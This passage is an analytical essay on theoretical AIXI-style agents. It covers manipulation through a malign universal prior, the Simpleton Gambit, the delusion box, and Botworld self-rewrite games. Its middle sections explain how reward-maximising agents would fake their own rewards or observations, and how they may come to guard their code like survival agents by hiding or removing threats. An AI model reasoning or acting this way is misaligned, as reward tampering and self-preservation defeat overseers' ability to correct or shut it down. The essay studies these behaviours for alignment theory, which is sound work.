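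Wyeth adds several obstacles. Adversaria must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, have plenty of spare computing power and care a great deal about influencing other universes. It may also have to coordinate with rival manipulators. If some reward pulling the release and others punish it, their influence could cancel out, although Wyeth allows that they might share enough aims to push in the same direction. Running a trillion simulations of AIXI wouldn't multiply Adversaria's weight by a trillion, for much the same reason that a million copies counted for no more than one.

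Experience also counts against Adversaria, though slowly. Each time a striking moment passes without interference, programs that predicted interference there lose their weight. Such moments also become rarer, because fewer than 1,024 steps can have a description under ten bits, which is about 0.1% of a life of a million steps. Wyeth still thinks that fear of Adversaria could influence an agent for many years, particularly around important decisions. He also notes that threats may stay credible for longer than promises, since an agent that gives in never finds out whether the threat was real. A promise about what happens after the anvil falls can also stay credible, because the agent can't test it beforehand.

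Limiting the programs, as AIXItl does, may not keep manipulators out. A commenter on Wyeth's essay favoured capping program length and running time in Solomonoff induction, because the capped version still has a bound on its total error. Another replied that a program with its own goals can also predict very well on average and make its one false prediction when it matters, and offered perhaps 400 dollars for a post explaining why the error bounds rule that out. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, claims that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to Christiano's argument at all. If so, replacing the universal prior wouldn't be enough to escape the argument.

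The argument is informal. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in it, but guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign "in practice". Even if the prior is malign, the people of Adversaria would seldom gain much if the anvil crushed AIXI. One of Wyeth's commenters expected them to ask for something irreversible and useful to them, such as building a copy of another agent or handing over all power. AIXI can do neither after it is crushed, so they would want it destroyed mainly if it stood in their way or had already done what they wanted.

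## Offers to trade away one's own mind, and when accepting is right

A dogmatic AIXI would turn down Zarncke's fraudster, but it would also turn down engineers offering a better machine, so an observer would learn nothing about its judgement from seeing it refuse the fraudster. A fairer test includes an offer that the agent ought to accept even though accepting means giving up its mind.

### The Simpleton Gambit

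In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), Orseau and Ring study agents closely based on AIXI that can rewrite their own code. The environment can't change the code but can read it, so it can reward the agent for having a certain program as well as for taking a certain action. Orseau and Ring use a thought experiment, the Simpleton Gambit, to ask whether such an agent would damage its own mind. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent would get the most reward by rewriting itself so that it can only take a default action from then on.

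In the running example, ten steps of safe work are worth 6. If the agent would receive 1 per step as a simpleton, the offer is worth 10. The simpleton won't know why the rewards arrive, but this doesn't lower the offer's value, because the agent decides beforehand and counts every reward the machine will receive. If the offer is false, the agent might be stuck with a program that earns 0.1 per step, or 1 in total. It should then accept only if it thinks the offer is more than about 56% likely to be genuine.

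The Simpleton Gambit differs from the anvil because the agent is certain to keep receiving percepts after it accepts. A persuader who promises paradise after the anvil is in effect claiming that the anvil is a Simpleton Gambit, and that percepts will continue there too.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a companion paper by Ring and Orseau, defines four agents that plan as AIXI does but want different things. The definitions imply which offers would tempt each agent to become a simpleton.

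| Agent | What it wants | Tempting offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | the largest sum of rewards over a fixed number of steps | more reward than its intact mind could earn |
| Goal-seeking | to reach a goal once, with the value halving for each step of delay | the goal reached sooner or more surely |
| Prediction-seeking | as many correct predictions of its percepts as possible | percepts that are much easier to predict |
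| Knowledge-seeking | to have ruled out as many hypotheses as possible by a future date | more informative data than it could gather itself |

The first two agents have a simple reason to accept, since they lose nothing they value if the environment supplies the rewards or achieves the goal for them. The prediction-seeking agent is harder to tempt. In a deterministic world, Solomonoff's predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes, so once the agent has made most of them, an easier world could prevent only the few that remain.

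The knowledge-seeking agent might accept an offer to become a simpleton, because data can rule out hypotheses even if no one understands the data. But a simpleton can't design experiments, so accepting would make sense only if the environment provided more information than the agent could have found by experimenting.

### The delusion box

A reward-maximiser may be able to get the maximum reward without anyone offering it. Ring and Orseau imagine a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that alters the percepts however the agent programs it to. The box represents any shortcut the designers didn't intend, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards.

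The reward-maximising agent sets the box to output a reward of 1 forever. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box's existence and $\bar r$ the reward per step it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would earn the maximum in a world without a box. It therefore starts using the box no later than when

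$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

For an agent that expects 0.8 per step, the threshold is about 83%, and for one that expects 0.02 it is about 51%.

The goal-seeking agent fakes the observations that would show the goal had been reached. If that takes two observations, and actually reaching the goal would take five actions, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above one-eighth. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to produce a predictable sequence. Both agents blind themselves because the faked observations replace the real ones, but the reward-maximiser can change its reward and still observe the world.

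Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything from a sequence it wrote itself. Orseau told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, that an agent can easily fake rewards but can't fake new knowledge. He said the 2011 version worked properly only in deterministic worlds, because it could mistake noise for information and watch a detuned television forever. A persuader could have tempted it with a noise generator. Orseau was then finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on a version without this flaw.

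According to Orseau, a knowledge-seeking agent assigns no value to jumping into a trap where every later observation is the same. An anvil that leaves only blank percepts would be such a trap, so a persuader would have to promise endless new observations to make it attractive.

### How a reward-maximiser comes to act like a survival agent

So far the agent can use the box without risk. Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's code as well as read it. The code is stored inside the world but runs on an infinitely fast computer outside it. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run.

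An agent in this position has to predict what its replacement would do. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, observe that AIXI takes for granted that its future versions will maximise utility. Ring and Orseau's agent values an action $a$ after a history $h$ by

$$v(h,a)=\sum_{o,\,c}\rho(o,c\mid ha)\,\big[w\,u(h')+v\big(h',\,c(h')\big)\big].$$

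Here $\rho$ gives the probability that the environment returns observation $o$ and program $c$, and $h'$ is the history after that step. The utility of the step is $u(h')$, its weight is $w$, and $c(h')$ is the action the new program will take next. AIXI's formula has a $\max$ in place of $c(h')$. If $c$ is a simpleton, $c(h')$ is always the same action, so this agent can foresee the bad choices that would follow.

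Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximiser with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 whenever its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. They argue that the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like the best survival agent under two conditions. First, the only possible programs are the original and a simpleton that sets the delusion box to output a reward of 0. Second, the agent can still see the outside world while the box alters its reward.

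The best reward-maximiser sets the box to 1 and receives the maximum reward while it has its original code, but it receives 0 if it has the simpleton's code. Its reward, like the survival agent's utility, is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact. Both agents plan equally far ahead, so the same policy is best for both.

As long as such an agent can keep its code safe, its life is worth 1, and nobody can offer more. Under the earlier condition for yielding, a persuader would therefore have to convince it that its code was in danger anyway.

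The result depends heavily on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton instead left the box at 1, the reward would stay at the maximum whichever program was running, and a pure reward-maximiser would have no reason to protect its code. It might even choose to be replaced. Suppose it has a hundred steps left and faces a 1% risk per step that something will overwrite its code and end its rewards for good. It expects about 63 units of reward. If someone offers to turn it into a simpleton with the box permanently stuck at 1, it accepts if it thinks the offer is more than 63% likely to be genuine. The survival agent would refuse even if it were certain the offer was genuine.

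Ring and Orseau argue for the equivalence but do not prove it as a formal theorem, and their argument covers only an agent that already knows the true environment. They think it reasonable to expect that a learning agent would end up behaving the same way. Such an agent could learn from temporary damage, because in this framework each percept includes the program the agent is currently running.

The survival agent can learn too little. In one of Ring and Orseau's examples, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step each time the agent takes action 0. Once the agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that action 0 deletes its code, it never tries that action again, even if the action has since become harmless.

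The other agents also gain reasons to survive. The goal-seeker may look for a safe place to use the box by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because it needs real information to stay safe, but each new piece may cause a prediction error. The knowledge-seeker grows more timid but doesn't become a survival agent, since staying intact doesn't guarantee it will learn anything.

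An agent that guards its code may still fail to guard its memory. Orseau told Muehlhauser in an interview that it seems difficult in general for an agent to notice when the environment has changed its record of the past. A persuader who could edit that record could make it show that he had always been honest.

### A game that only a mindless robot can win

In a forum debate, Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a game in which refusing the offer is a mistake. The game is set in Botworld, a simulated grid where robots can read one another's programs. It has two squares and lasts three steps. The player's robot starts in the home square on the left, and a second robot, which holds a very valuable item, starts on the right. The player wants the second robot to be in the home square at the end.

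The robot on the right moves left only if another robot has been in its square for two turns and is running the smallest Turing machine that never acts. To win, the player's robot must move right and then rewrite itself as that machine.

Soares imagined AIXItl running the player's robot. It would find a program that moves right and rewrites itself, and would then copy that program's outputs. The robot would move right but still be running AIXItl, so the other robot would stay where it was. Soares concluded that AIXItl is built on the mistaken assumption that it will do as well as the best program it finds if it produces the same outputs, which is true only if nobody can inspect its code.

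One critic thought the plan would work as described, because if the program's rewrite command went out through the robot's real output channel, it would rewrite the robot, which would then win. Another thought AIXI wouldn't find the plan, because nothing in its model lets an output reprogram it.

They were assuming different hardware. In a later discussion, Soares distinguished two ways to connect AIXItl to a robot. It can't rewrite itself if its outputs control only the motors. It can if they control its program registers, but the result is no longer AIXItl, and its next program might not contain any model of the environment. A commenter expected the second kind of machine to replace itself with something useless very quickly, because it wouldn't begin with a good model of self-modification.

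Another critic argued that experience would correct the mistake. AIXI would stand idle only until idling failed to bring the item. That failure would rule out every program that had predicted success, leaving programs that don't treat idling as the same as a rewrite. Another objection was that a learning agent can't fairly be expected to win a game it plays only once. Soares replied that he had assumed AIXI was already trained on the game. He later allowed that it might be possible to train a variant that could rewrite itself and win a similar game, but he didn't know how.

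The reply about experience is right that, after enough losses, AIXI would stop expecting idleness to win. But if its outputs reach only the motors, it still has no winning action. Its failure would then be due to a limit of its hardware, and we couldn't use it to assess AIXI's judgement.

If one of the robot's actions is a command that rewrites AIXI's program, AIXI could learn to use it like any other action. The trainers would have to restore its program after every game and let it receive the reward. AIXI would then learn that the command leads to the reward, even though it would still believe it had chosen every action between the two.

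After this training, as with the hour-long shutdowns, every rewrite in AIXI's history would have ended with someone restoring it. AIXI might therefore expect to be restored again, and a persuader could exploit this by offering a small prize for a rewrite that nobody would reverse. Showing AIXI other robots that stayed mindless would give it some evidence that a rewrite can be permanent.

Restoring AIXI also hides a conflict between its interests and the player's. In a single game with no restoration, the player gets the item, while the mindless robot may receive no reward. If AIXI fully understood this, it would have no reason to sacrifice itself. Like V_V's spaceship pilot, it might make the choice its designers wanted only because it wrongly expected a reward.

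### Refusing every offer or only the bad ones

An agent that refuses every offer behaves differently from one with good judgement only when an offer is genuine. The table shows the average reward for each if 70% or 10% of offers are genuine. It uses the numbers from the ten-step Simpleton Gambit, where refusing earns 6, accepting a genuine offer earns 10 and accepting a false one earns 1.

| Rule | 70% genuine | 10% genuine |
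|---|---|---|
| Accept every offer | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Refuse every offer | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Accept only genuine offers | 8.8 | 6.4 |

If most offers are genuine, an agent that refuses them all scores 2.8 lower than one with perfect judgement. If only a tenth are genuine, refusing them all scores only 0.4 lower, while accepting them all scores 4.5 lower. Designers who expect most offers to be fraudulent might therefore reasonably settle for an agent that refuses every offer.

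But stubbornness protects an agent only if it recognises that an action would destroy it. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to Ring and Orseau, gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. A stronger wish to live wouldn't have helped him. Similarly, a persuader could tell a survival agent that the anvil's release opens a ventilation shaft. If the agent believed this, it would pull the release however much it valued its code.

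Requiring a proof before any change to the agent's code can still lead to bad decisions. Fallenstein and Soares study agents that approve a self-modification only when they can find a suitable proof about it. Such agents are difficult to design because there are mathematical limits on how far a system can reason about itself. Rules that are too strong can lead to contradictions and then to obviously bad changes, while rules that are too weak prevent the agent from approving even obviously good ones. The player's robot in Botworld might lose the prize only because it couldn't complete the proof.

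An agent also needs a stable standard for judging changes to itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, find that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates its consequences and judges them by its current utility function. If the agent judged by its new utility function instead, a persuader could offer to make it value every possible percept at the maximum, and the change would look perfect even if the agent then sat idle while its laboratory burned down.

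A reward-maximiser could learn to refuse these offers if every one it had seen turned out badly, but a credible enough promise of more reward would still overcome that habit.

Judging offers comes more naturally to such an agent, because it weighs an offer the same way it chooses any other action. It could watch other robots accept rewrites and learn which promises people keep, or learn to recognise a rewrite that nobody will reverse. This evidence would help it accept the right offers in Botworld and the Simpleton Gambit, where people or other robots can check what happens afterwards. It would help much less against Zarncke's fraudster, whose promise nobody can check.
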